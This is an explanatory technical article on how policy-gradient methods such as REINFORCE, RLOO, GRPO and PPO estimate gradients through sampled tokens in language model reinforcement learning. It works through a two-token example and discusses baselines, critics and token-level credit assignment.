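# How gradients pass through sampled tokens in language model reinforcement learning, and what they miss

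## Why a sampled token stops backpropagation

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on rewards. A checking program, a person or another model grades each response the model writes, and an update to the model's parameters then makes highly graded responses more likely. Developers apply it late in training, once the model can predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides this late stage, called post-training, into fine-tuning on instructions, fine-tuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify.

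In instruction fine-tuning, the target text exists before training starts, and the model's error is a smooth function of the probabilities the model gives to that text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the text by drawing tokens at random, and the reward is calculated only after the draw. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which needs an unbroken chain of derivatives from the reward back to the parameters, and drawing a token at random breaks that chain. Training still works because the average reward has a useful derivative, even though the reward of a single draw does not.

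### From parameters to a reward

A token may be a word, a piece of a word or a single character, and it comes from a finite vocabulary, as *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) sets out. Given a prompt and whatever text follows it so far, the network computes one real number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

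π_θ(k | text so far) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the logit of token k, and θ stands for all the model's parameters. The probabilities depend only on differences between logits. With two tokens, logits of 0 and 0 give each a probability of 0.5, while logits of 1.39 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.8 and 0.2.

The resulting distribution over the next token is the policy, π_θ. To generate a response, the software draws one token from the policy, appends it to the text, runs the network again and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

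A rollout is one complete response. It may contain a long stretch of reasoning before the answer, and it may also contain tool calls. In the set-up of *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), text written by the model alternates with text returned by the environment, such as search results or error messages. The policy covers only the model's own tokens. In that set-up, the rollout earns a single reward at its end. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao et al., 2026) lists the usual sources of rewards: a deterministic checker or executable test, a learned reward model, and human preferences.

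A training step then runs as follows.

1. The system takes a batch of prompts and samples one or more responses to each from the current policy.
2. A reward function gives each response a number.
3. The trainer converts rewards into advantages, typically by subtracting some average, so that a response which did better than its peers gets a positive number and a worse one a negative number.
4. The trainer computes a gradient, moves the parameters a small distance along it, and sends the new parameters to the machines that do the sampling.

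The next step starts from the changed policy, so the model generates its own training data as it goes.

### A model with two tokens

The calculus can be checked by hand in a small example where a model writes two tokens. The first token is *a* or *b*, which can represent two ways to approach a problem. The second is the answer, which earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

The model has three parameters: u is the logit of *a*, v_a is the logit of a correct answer after *a*, and v_b is the logit of a correct answer after *b*. The competing token always has logit 0, which reduces softmax to the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Let u = 0, v_a = 1.39 and v_b = −1.39. Then *a* and *b* each have probability 0.5, and the answer is correct with probability 0.8 after *a* and 0.2 after *b*. The expected reward is

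J = σ(u)·σ(v_a) + (1 − σ(u))·σ(v_b) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

In a real model, the same weights produce all three logits, so changing u would also change the other two. Treating them as separate parameters shows which one receives which part of the signal.

### The chain rule and the zero in it

Backpropagation is the chain rule, organised well. *Automatic differentiation in ML* (2018) describes the general method: software breaks a program into elementary operations whose derivatives it knows, then multiplies those derivatives together. The operations form a graph, with parameters at one end and the loss, the number that training reduces, at the other. If a parameter θ affects a logit z, the logit affects a probability p, and the probability affects the loss L, then

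dL/dθ = (dL/dp) · (dp/dz) · (dz/dθ)

Backpropagation evaluates this product starting from the loss. One backward pass gives the derivative of a single loss with respect to every parameter, which makes networks with billions of parameters trainable.

A product of derivatives is also zero when any one factor is zero, and sampling a token contributes such a factor. We can write the draw of the first token as a function that picks a number ω uniformly between 0 and 1 and outputs *a* if ω is below σ(u), and *b* otherwise. All the randomness is in ω, which no parameter affects, so we can hold ω fixed and vary u. If ω = 0.3, the token is *a* both at u = 0, where the threshold σ(u) is 0.5, and at u = 0.01, where it is 0.5025. The token changes from *b* to *a* only if ω is between 0.5 and 0.5025, and this interval shrinks as the change in u shrinks. The derivative of the token with respect to u is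 therefore zero for every ω except the one exactly at the threshold, where it does not exist.

In *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) made the same observation about artificial neurons with a random on-or-off output. *Probability distributions* (2017), a documentation page for the widely used neural-network library PyTorch, also warns that one cannot backpropagate directly through random samples.

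Averaging over many draws does not help if each draw is differentiated first. *Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness* (Arya, Schauer and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a coin that gives 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its mean is p, so the derivative of the mean is 1. With the noise held fixed, the derivative of each flip is almost surely 0, so the average of the derivatives is also 0. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) states that one may swap differentiation and averaging only if the cost varies continuously with the parameter for every value of the noise, a condition the coin violates.

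Backpropagation can pass through a random draw if the draw changes smoothly with the model's parameters. A draw from a bell curve with mean μ and width s, for example, can be written as μ + s·ε, where ε is standard noise, and with ε fixed the draw moves smoothly as μ changes. Discrete tokens are enough to stop backpropagation because, with the noise fixed, a small change in the parameters either leaves the token the same or switches it to a different one. The reward is often a second obstacle. A maths checker or a unit test returns pass or fail, and a human rater returns a number without a derivative. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) allows for a black-box cost, meaning one whose output is all that can be observed. Replacing tokens with a continuous output would therefore often not be enough to let backpropagation through, since a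 pass/fail test, for example, would still have a zero derivative.

### Why the expected reward still has a slope

Now take the average first. For a prompt x and a response y with reward R(x, y), the expected reward is

J(θ) = E_x [ Σ_y π_θ(y | x) · R(x, y) ]

The sum has finitely many terms because the vocabulary is finite and training runs cap the length of a response; *ReLaX* (2025) includes the cap in its objective. The reward for a given text does not depend on θ, so rewards can differ sharply between texts without preventing J from being differentiable. The parameters enter only through π_θ(y | x), a product of softmax probabilities, which are smooth functions of the logits. J is therefore as smooth as the network that computes the logits.

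When the model uses tools, the sum also contains the probabilities of the environment's replies. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* assumes that these probabilities and the distribution of tasks don't depend on θ, so they act as constants too. This assumption is reasonable for a search engine or a code sandbox within a single step.

In the two-token model the derivatives come out directly:

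- ∂J/∂u = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15
- ∂J/∂v_a = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08
- ∂J/∂v_b = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08

The first line is a case of a theorem that Bengio and colleagues prove for any random binary unit. It is also consistent with a single draw being flat. If a million rollouts are repeated with the same noise after u rises by 0.01, the first token stays the same in 997,500 of them and flips from *b* to *a* in the other 2,500. Each flip raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.6, which gives 1,500 extra correct answers per million on average, or 0.0015 = 0.15 × 0.01 per rollout. The slope of J comes entirely from these rare flips, which differentiating each draw separately misses.

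*Gradient Estimator of Discrete Random Variables* (Liao, 2020) gives the exact gradient as a sum over all possible outcomes. For a language model, each outcome is a full response, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. That is too many to list, so training has to estimate the gradient from a sample of them.

### Bias and variance

An estimate ĝ computed from random rollouts is random. Its bias, E[ĝ] − ∇J, is the difference between its mean and the true gradient. Its variance is its average squared distance from its mean. Mohamed and colleagues explain that guarantees of convergence in stochastic optimisation rely on unbiased estimates, and that low variance allows larger steps and so faster training.

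Two bad estimators of ∂J/∂u illustrate the extremes of bias and variance. Backpropagation through the draw always returns 0, so it has zero variance and a bias of −0.15, which more rollouts can't reduce. The other estimator takes the difference in reward between a rollout at u = 0.01 and an independent one at u = 0, then divides by 0.01. Its bias is negligible, but each reward is 0 or 1 with roughly equal probability, and the division multiplies that noise by 100. This gives a standard deviation of about 71 around a true value of 0.15. Estimating the derivative to within a tenth of its value would take about 22 million pairs of rollouts, and the procedure would have to be repeated for v_a.

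Usable methods lie between these. Nearly all reinforcement learning of language models relies on the score-function estimator, which is unbiased and covers every parameter in one backward pass, but is noisy. Relaxations replace the discrete choice of a token with a continuous approximation, which generally introduces some bias. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (He and Wu, 2026) proves that, for the common discrete distributions, no weighting of the downstream function's derivative gives the correct gradient for every differentiable function, so some such bias is unavoidable.

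### On-policy and off-policy data

The expectation in J runs over responses from the current policy. Data are on-policy if that policy sampled them and off-policy if a different one did. A plain average of rewards over off-policy data estimates the expected reward of the policy that sampled the data, not the current one. Suppose the rollouts were sampled when the model chose *a* with probability 0.9. Their mean reward is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, while the current J is 0.5.

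Gholipour and colleagues found that sampling took 49% of the time of a training step on an ordinary production workload and 58% on one with long reasoning, and they cite other measurements from roughly 70% to over 90%. Many systems therefore keep sampling while the trainer updates. This makes training off-policy, because some rollouts come from a policy that is several updates old.

Even with no delay, the data are usually a little off-policy, because the inference engine samples the tokens and separate software computes the gradients. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the two load the same parameters but assign different probabilities to the same token because they round and order their arithmetic differently. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) reports an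 average gap of only 0.0008 nats (units of natural logarithm) per token for a standard engine, but at that rate a response of 10,000 tokens accumulates 8 nats, a factor of about 3,000 in the probability of the whole text. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the probability of a single token can differ by as much as 1.0, meaning that one engine was nearly certain of a token to which the other gave almost no probability. Trainers can correct for such gaps by reweighting with the importance ratio, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it.

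### Dependence, estimator and code

The statement that the gradient "does not reach" some part of a computation can mean three different things, and one can be true of a run while another is false.

The expected reward can depend on a parameter even when a sampled token blocks backpropagation between them. For example, the expected reward changes with the logit u at a rate of 0.15. Schulman and colleagues say that one quantity *influences* another if any path through the graph joins them, and *deterministically influences* it if some path joins them without passing through a sampled quantity. The logit u influences the reward but does not deterministically influence it.

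The score-function estimator has a term for u, but backpropagation through the draw does not. Some dependences have no term in either. For example, each update changes the policy that generates later rollouts, but J describes only the current policy.

**The loss as coded can drop that term.** Programmers write a surrogate loss, an expression designed so that its derivative equals the estimator, and backpropagation computes that derivative. In PyTorch's example, the surrogate is minus the log-probability of the sampled action times the reward, with the reward treated as a constant. This is correct when the reward comes from a unit test. But suppose the reward in the two-token model also includes a penalty equal to σ(u), the model's probability of choosing *a*. The true derivative with respect to u becomes 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.10. Code that treats the penalty as a constant still yields 0.15 on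 average, because subtracting the same constant from every reward doesn't change the expected gradient. Training would then push u in the wrong direction because the code omits the penalty's derivative, not because tokens are discrete.

The general surrogate loss of Schulman and colleagues avoids this error by adding a second sum, which preserves the derivatives of costs that depend directly on the parameters. The loss still treats the rewards that multiply the log-probabilities as fixed, which *DiCE* (2018) says "severs the functional dependency" on θ. The first derivative is correct anyway, but differentiating the loss a second time can give a wrong answer.

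## Deriving the policy gradient for a sequence of tokens

A few lines of algebra turn the gradient of the expected reward J into an average over the model's own responses, so we can estimate it by sampling.

### From a sum to an average

For a single prompt x, only the probabilities in J depend on the parameters, so the gradient is

∇J = Σ_y R(x, y) · ∇π_θ(y | x)

Sampling cannot estimate this sum directly, because its terms lack the weights π_θ(y | x) that would make it an average over the model's responses. Multiplying and dividing every term by π_θ(y | x) puts those weights in:

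∇J = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) · R(x, y) · [∇π_θ(y | x) / π_θ(y | x)]

The bracket is the derivative of a logarithm, since ∇log π = ∇π / π. Therefore

∇J = E_y [ R(x, y) · ∇log π_θ(y | x) ]

The gradient ∇log π_θ(y | x) is called the score of the response. It points in the direction in which a small step in the parameters raises the response's log-probability fastest. The score-function estimator multiplies each sampled response's score by its reward and averages the products.

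The estimator requires only the value of R for each sampled response, because no step in this derivation differentiates R. A unit test that returns pass or fail can therefore serve as the reward.

*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) studied this estimator in networks of units with random outputs. The name REINFORCE comes from that paper and stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is a learning rate, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline, and the characteristic eligibility is the score. Williams proved that the average update is proportional to the gradient of the expected reward when all weights share one learning rate.

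Williams also showed how to combine the estimator with backpropagation when only a network's outputs are random, as in a language model. The score with respect to a logit is 1 − π_k for the token k that the model drew and −π_j for every other token j. Backpropagation carries these values back to the weights through the network's differentiable operations.

### Splitting the score among tokens

The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum and the score splits the same way:

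∇log π_θ(y | x) = Σ_t ∇log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here y_t is token t and y_<t is the text before it. The model has to sample tokens one at a time, but a single forward pass over the finished text computes all these probabilities, as Han and Hu (2026) point out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*.

In this form, the whole reward multiplies the score of every token. Some tasks give rewards at several points, for example after each tool call. A token cannot affect a reward that arrived before it, and the estimator can leave such rewards out, because a token's score averages to zero over the tokens the model might have drawn:

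Σ_k π_θ(k) · ∇log π_θ(k) = Σ_k ∇π_θ(k) = ∇1 = 0

An earlier reward is a constant as far as the draw is concerned, so its product with the score also averages to zero and contributes only noise. Without these products, the gradient is

∇J = E [ Σ_t ∇log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) · (reward after token t) ]

Williams suggested this refinement but omitted the details. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved a general result, the policy gradient theorem, in which the expected later reward replaces the sampled one:

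∇J = Σ_s d(s) Σ_k ∇π_θ(k | s) · Q(s, k)

For a language model, s is the prompt plus the text so far, d(s) is the probability that a rollout passes through s, and Q(s, k) is the expected later reward if the model writes token k after s. The formula contains no derivative of d(s), even though changing the parameters also changes which texts the model reaches. The Q values at earlier tokens account for that effect, because each token choice determines which texts can follow.

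### The gradients of the two-token model

In the two-token model, the exact gradients are 0.15 for u, the logit of starting with *a*, and 0.08 for v_a, the logit of a correct answer after *a*.

Holding the first token fixed and differentiating the answer's success probability, which is smooth, gives the correct gradient for v_a but misses the gradient for u. After *a*, the success probability is σ(v_a), and its derivative with respect to v_a is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Half of all rollouts start with *a*, so the average over rollouts is 0.08. Neither σ(v_a) nor σ(v_b) contains u, so the gradient for u is 0 instead of 0.15. Training this way would improve the answers after each approach but never make the better approach more common.

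The score-function estimator does give u a gradient. The score for u is 0.5 when the model samples *a* and −0.5 when it samples *b*, and there are four kinds of rollout.

| Rollout | Probability | Reward | Score for u | Reward × score | (Reward − 0.5) × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, correct | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| *a*, wrong | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| *b*, correct | 0.1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
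| *b*, wrong | 0.4 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The product of reward and score averages 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15. For v_a, the score is 0.2 when the answer after *a* is correct, −0.8 when it is wrong, and 0 when the rollout starts with *b*. The product then averages 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

In the same model, crediting a token with earlier rewards adds variance to the gradient estimate. Suppose every rollout that starts with *a* earns an immediate bonus of 1. If the trainer credits the answer token with that bonus, the estimate for v_a still averages 0.08, but its variance rises from 0.0096 to 0.1216.

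### Why a baseline adds no bias

A baseline b is a number that the trainer subtracts from the reward. Subtracting it changes the average gradient estimate by −E[b · ∇log π_θ(y | x)]. If b does not depend on the sampled response, this change is zero, because b can be moved outside the average and the average score is zero. The baseline may still depend on the prompt, and a token's baseline may also depend on the text before that token.

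The last column of the table uses a baseline of 0.5, the expected reward. Its average is still 0.15, but the variance falls from 0.1025 to 0.04. Reducing the standard error of the gradient estimate for u to a tenth of the gradient's value takes about 456 rollouts without the baseline and 178 with it. Wrong answers, which had no effect without the baseline, now contribute to the estimate. For example, a wrong answer after *b* raises u.

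The expected reward is not the best baseline for every parameter. According to Schulman and colleagues, the variance for a single parameter is lowest when the baseline is E[R·s²] / E[s²], where s is that parameter's score. This formula gives 0.5 for u but 0.2 for v_a. A wrong answer after *a* is rare, but its score is four times as large in magnitude as that of a correct one, so with a high baseline wrong answers dominate the variance. Raising the baseline from 0 to 0.5 increases the variance for v_a from 0.0096 to 0.0136, though the total over all three parameters falls from 0.170 to 0.067.

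In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to long responses. They derive a baseline for each token that accounts for the size of its accumulated gradient, which they approximate from the probabilities in the forward pass. With this baseline, groups of 4 rollouts matched the performance of groups of 32, and training used over 65% fewer tokens.

Unbiased estimates do not guarantee that training finds the best policy. Williams discusses the simplest case, a choice between two actions with rewards of 0 or 1 and no baseline. The learner always settles on one action, sometimes the worse one, even though its average update always favours the better one. Every success makes the sampled action more likely, so a run of lucky successes can reduce the other action's probability almost to zero before the learner has tried it enough.

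### The surrogate loss and its stop-gradient

For G rollouts with advantages A_i, the usual surrogate loss is

L = −(1/G) Σ_i stop(A_i) · Σ_t log π_θ(y_i,t | x, y_i,<t)

Here stop(·) is the stop-gradient, which makes the software treat the advantage as a constant. The log-probabilities stay differentiable because all of the gradient passes through them. The minus sign is there because optimisers minimise.

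If one rollout of the two-token model draws *a* and answers correctly, with a baseline of 0.5, the loss is −0.5 × (log 0.5 + log 0.8) ≈ 0.46. Its derivative is −0.25 with respect to u and −0.1 with respect to v_a, so a gradient descent step raises both logits. Only the gradient of L matters. The value 0.46 is a poor measure of progress because L is not an estimate of −J.

When the reward comes from a unit test, the stop-gradient has no effect because the software has no derivative for the reward. It matters when the baseline depends on the policy's parameters, for instance when it comes from a network that shares weights with the policy. Suppose the code for the two-token model calculates the baseline from the current parameters as σ(u)σ(v_a) + (1 − σ(u))σ(v_b) and omits the stop-gradient. The baseline still equals 0.5, but the software also differentiates it and multiplies that derivative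 by the log-probability of the response. The average gradient for u becomes about 0.33 instead of 0.15. The error would be larger for a real response, whose log-probability sums over many more tokens.

Van Krieken, Tomczak and ten Teije (2021) warn in *Storchastic* that people often implement surrogate losses incorrectly, which biases the gradient. They give such mistakes as one reason for building a library that handles the estimation automatically.

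### Graphs that mix random and differentiable steps

Some parts of a training objective depend on the parameters through random tokens, others depend on them directly, and many objectives contain both. Schulman and colleagues give one rule for all such cases. They draw the computation as a graph in which each node is an input, a differentiable or other deterministic operation, or a random draw, and they mark some nodes as costs. The gradient of the expected total cost is

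E [ Σ_w ∇log p(w) · (sum of costs that w influences) + Σ_c ∇c ]

The first sum is over the random draws w that the parameter influences deterministically, meaning with no other draw in between. The second is over the costs c that the parameter influences in the same way. Rewards are costs with the opposite sign.

In the two-token model, u deterministically influences only the first draw, so it gets one score term, multiplied by the reward. The parameter v_a gets a score term from the second draw. If the objective also includes a penalty of σ(u), then u affects the penalty directly, and the second sum, which ordinary backpropagation calculates, adds the −0.25 that the faulty code left out.

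Under this rule, a search engine's reply has no score term. The reply is a random draw, but the model's parameters affect it only through tokens the model has already drawn. The reply's probabilities therefore need not be differentiable, and the trainer does not have to know them. Schulman and colleagues also prove that, at each draw, the trainer may subtract as a baseline any quantity that the draw does not influence. A token's baseline can therefore use the prompt, earlier tokens and other rollouts, but not the tokens that follow it.

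### Baselines from groups of rollouts

Easy prompts have higher expected rewards than hard ones, so each prompt needs its own baseline. A trainer can get one by sampling a group of G responses to the same prompt. REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO, takes the average reward of the other responses:

b_i = (1/(G − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} R_j

The other responses are independent of response i, so this baseline adds no bias. Han and Hu credit the method to Kool and colleagues (2019). *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) cites Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) for the method's use with language models.

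Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, subtracts the mean of the whole group. As *Li²SAO* (2026) sets out, it also divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (R_i − mean of group) / (standard deviation of group)

In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient.

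Han and Hu show that subtracting the group mean gives exactly the RLOO gradient multiplied by (G − 1)/G. The learning rate absorbs that factor, so including R_i in the mean does little harm, although it appears to break the condition for an unbiased baseline. With rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, for example, RLOO gives each success an advantage of 1/3 and the failure −1. Subtracting the group mean gives 0.25 and −0.75, three quarters as much. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, here 0.5, and gets 0.5 and −1.5. This division changes the gradient more than the choice of mean does, because it rescales each prompt's gradient by a factor that depends on the sampled rewards.

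Groups also cause delays. *Li²SAO* notes that the trainer cannot calculate any advantage in a group until the slowest response has finished, and in the meantime the policy moves further from the one that sampled the finished responses.

### Learned value functions

A value function V, also called a critic, predicts the expected reward from the text so far. It is usually a second neural network trained on the rewards of past rollouts. According to *Le Critique* (2026), the value of the prompt alone equals the expected leave-one-out baseline. A critic can therefore replace a group of rollouts, so the trainer needs only one rollout per prompt. A critic can also give every token its own baseline. An inaccurate critic used as a baseline still leaves the gradient unbiased but may make it noisier.

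The value function can be a poor baseline for an individual parameter, although *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes it as the standard near-optimal choice. In the two-token model, the value after *a* is 0.8. With that baseline for the answer token, the gradient estimate for v_a has a variance of 0.0352, almost four times the variance with no baseline.

A critic can also take over part of the reward's role. Let δ_t be the value after token t minus the value before it, with the actual reward in place of the value at the end of the response. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that also limits how far an update moves the policy, commonly calculates the advantage as

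A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel and the advantage is the final reward minus the value before token t, so the critic acts as an ordinary baseline. At λ = 0, only δ_t remains, so each token gets credit for the change in predicted reward that it caused.

In the two-token model, the exact value is 0.5 at the start, 0.8 after *a* and 0.2 after *b*. With λ = 0, the advantage is 0.3 for drawing *a* and −0.3 for drawing *b*. The corresponding scores are 0.5 and −0.5, so the product is 0.15 in both cases. Every rollout therefore gives the exact gradient for u, with zero variance.

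Errors in the critic can become errors in the gradient. If the critic wrongly predicted 0.5 after both tokens, the first token's advantage at λ = 0 would always be 0 and u would get no gradient, just as with the shortcut that held the first token fixed. At λ = 1, the same critic would still give 0.15 on average. Sutton and colleagues proved that the gradient stays exact with a learned substitute for Q if the substitute's derivatives match the policy's scores and its training has converged. A footnote in their paper suggests that only functions linear in those scores may qualify, which would rule out most neural networks.

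### One reward for every token

When the only reward comes at the end, no token has earlier rewards to drop. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO then gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a single step in the middle of a proof earned the reward, the preamble and any detours also get full credit. Williams noted the same limitation in 1992, describing REINFORCE as especially slow over many time steps because it works by "essentially spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

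Giving every token in a response the same credit adds noise to the gradient but does not bias it. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that uniform credit wastes gradient on uninformative tokens and dilutes it at decisive ones, which is true of a single rollout. But averaged over many rollouts, a token choice with no effect on the reward gets no net push, because it occurs as often in good responses as in bad ones.

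The noise can be large. Suppose the two-token model writes 100 more tokens after its answer, each an even choice between two symbols that do not affect the reward. One logit, w, controls all of these choices. The true gradient for w is zero. With a baseline of 0.5, one rollout's estimate is ±0.5 times the sum of 100 scores of ±0.5, so the estimate has a standard deviation of 2.5. The gradient for u, which controls the choice that matters most, is only 0.15. In a real model the same weights produce all the logits, so the irrelevant tokens add noise to the updates for the important ones. The variance here grows linearly with the number of tokens, which Schulman and colleagues report is common for this estimator.

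Updates can still separate useful tokens from useless ones when a batch contains both good and bad responses. In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured each token's log-probability before and after single GRPO steps. For nearly half the tokens, it moved in the opposite direction to the token's advantage. These reversals largely disappeared when they trained only on successful responses.

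To explain this, Cheng and colleagues approximate the change in a token's log-probability as a sum over every token in the batch. Each token in the batch contributes its advantage multiplied by the overlap between its score and the original token's score. The overlap is mostly negligible unless the two are the same token and the model gave both a low probability. When a word occurs in both successful and failed responses, the increases and decreases in its log-probability therefore partly cancel, while a word specific to successful responses keeps its increase.

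They tested the approximation by removing selected tokens from the loss. Removed tokens that met both conditions would have raised the target token's probability about 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for randomly chosen tokens. They also estimated token values by sampling continuations. In both successful and failed responses, the tokens that GRPO made more likely had higher values on average than those it made less likely. This supports the idea that cancellation assigns some credit within responses. Unlike a critic, however, cancellation depends on the responses in the batch sharing tokens.

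### Tests of finer credit

Several methods estimate credit for parts of a response. TreeRPO, for example, samples several continuations from intermediate points in the reasoning and compares their rewards, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*. This requires extra sampling for each prompt. The alternative is a critic accurate enough to use with λ = 0. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) built one in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*.

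Manvi and colleagues give their critic, a language model, other responses to the same prompt and their rewards before it predicts the value of a partial response. The other responses show what a correct answer looks like and how the policy tends to behave. They are independent of the token being evaluated, so the critic's predictions remain a valid baseline. When they instead trained a critic on the response it was evaluating and that response's reward, it reproduced the reward, which would make every advantage zero and leave the policy with no learning signal.

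The critic's accuracy was measured against true values estimated by sampling 8 continuations from each of 9 points in 16 responses. In the middle third of a response, the critic's error was 0.12, compared with 0.29 for an ordinary critic given only the current response.

They then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, on 1,024 new samples with each method. The results on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, were as follows.

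| Method | Accuracy on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 9.48% |
| GRPO | 18.96% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0.99 | 17.29% |
| PPO, new critic, λ = 0.99 | 16.56% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0 | 11.46% |
| PPO, new critic, λ = 0 | 29.27% |

At λ = 0.99 the better critic made no difference, because the final reward still dominated every token's advantage. At λ = 0, where the critic alone assigns credit within the response, the ordinary critic's errors removed most of the benefit of training, while the better critic produced the best result in the table. It also beat GRPO on the three other mathematics tests, by 70.31% to 58.05% on AMC 2023 and by smaller margins on the others.

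The comparison between the two critics is fairer than the one with GRPO, because both critics learned from the same large set of earlier responses, whereas GRPO used only the new samples. Manvi and colleagues kept the critic fixed during this short training run, so the experiment does not show whether its predictions would stay accurate as the policy changed over a longer run. They also tested only one small model, on math problems with pass/fail rewards.

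*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) derives token rewards from a process reward model, which grades the intermediate steps of a solution. Adding these rewards to GRPO reached the same test performance in a third to a quarter of the training steps, with the largest gains on competition-level problems. This is weaker evidence about noise, because the process reward model supplies information that the final reward lacks. Adding its grades to the reward can therefore change what the policy learns as well as how quickly it learns.

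## Tracing which parts of the model receive the signal

In a real language model, an update changes the shared weights that compute the logits. Backpropagation carries the signal from a sampled token's logits down through the network and into the computation at earlier positions in the text. But the choice of token at an earlier position gets credit only through that token's own score.

### The gradient on the logits

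Williams's values for the score on each logit follow from the definition of softmax. For a sampled token s,

log π_s = z_s − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The derivative of z_s with respect to a logit z_k is 1 if k is the sampled token and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the log-sum is exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is π_k. Multiplying the difference by the advantage A gives the gradient on each logit:

A · (1[k sampled] − π_k)

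Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, and the model samples the second. The table's last two columns show the probabilities after each logit moves by a tenth of its gradient.

| Token | Probability | Gradient, A = +1 | After the step, A = +1 | After the step, A = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | −0.70 | 0.6738 | 0.7246 |
| 2 (sampled) | 0.20 | +0.80 | 0.2237 | 0.1782 |
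| 3 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.0819 | 0.0778 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.0206 | 0.0193 |

With a positive advantage, tokens 3 and 4 become slightly more likely even though their logits fall, because the logit of token 1 falls much further. With a negative advantage, token 1 gains all the probability that token 2 loses, and some from tokens 3 and 4. Penalising an unlikely token can therefore concentrate probability on the token that was already most likely.

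The gradients on the unsampled tokens contain no information about how good those tokens are. Token 3 gets −0.08 whether it would have led to a correct answer or not. The trainer learns about it only from rollouts that draw it, about 8 in 100. Averaged over all possible draws, the gradient on a logit is

π_k · (Q_k − V)

where Q_k is again the expected later reward after token k, and V is the expected reward before the draw. A token with a probability of one in a million has an average gradient of at most about a millionth, however good it is, and most training runs would rarely draw it.

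The signal is also weak where the model is nearly certain. If the model draws a token that has probability 0.999, the gradient on that token's logit is 0.001·A. If it draws the alternative, the gradient on the alternative's logit is 0.999·A, but this happens only once in a thousand draws on average. The average squared length of the score on the logits is 1 − Σ_k π_k², which is 0.46 in the example above and 0.002 for two tokens with probabilities 0.999 and 0.001.

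### Two routes back through a transformer

A transformer, the standard design for language models, keeps a vector called a hidden state for every position in the text. Each layer updates these vectors, starting with an attention step that brings in information from earlier positions. This step compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position, then adds up the earlier positions' value vectors, giving more weight to closer matches. A small feed-forward network then transforms the result. After the last layer, a matrix turns each hidden state into logits for the next token.

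Take token 400 of a rollout. Its gradient travels as follows.

1. Backpropagation starts from the gradient on the logits for token 400 and converts it into a gradient on the hidden state that produced them.
2. It works down through the layers at that position and calculates a gradient for the weights in each.
3. At every attention step, part of the gradient branches off to the keys and values of earlier positions, and from there into their hidden states and the weights that computed them.
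4. Because all positions use the same weights, the software adds up the contributions from every position and every token in the batch.

Through this attention route, the reward for token 400 can change what the network computes at position 100. The model may learn to work out a partial sum there because it helps the model predict a later token. Gradients also reach the prompt and tool outputs this way, even though the model didn't sample that text and trainers mask it out of the loss.

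Gradients through attention can only improve the computation at position 100 given the token already there. The choice of that token gets credit only through its score multiplied by the advantage. We can call this path the score route.

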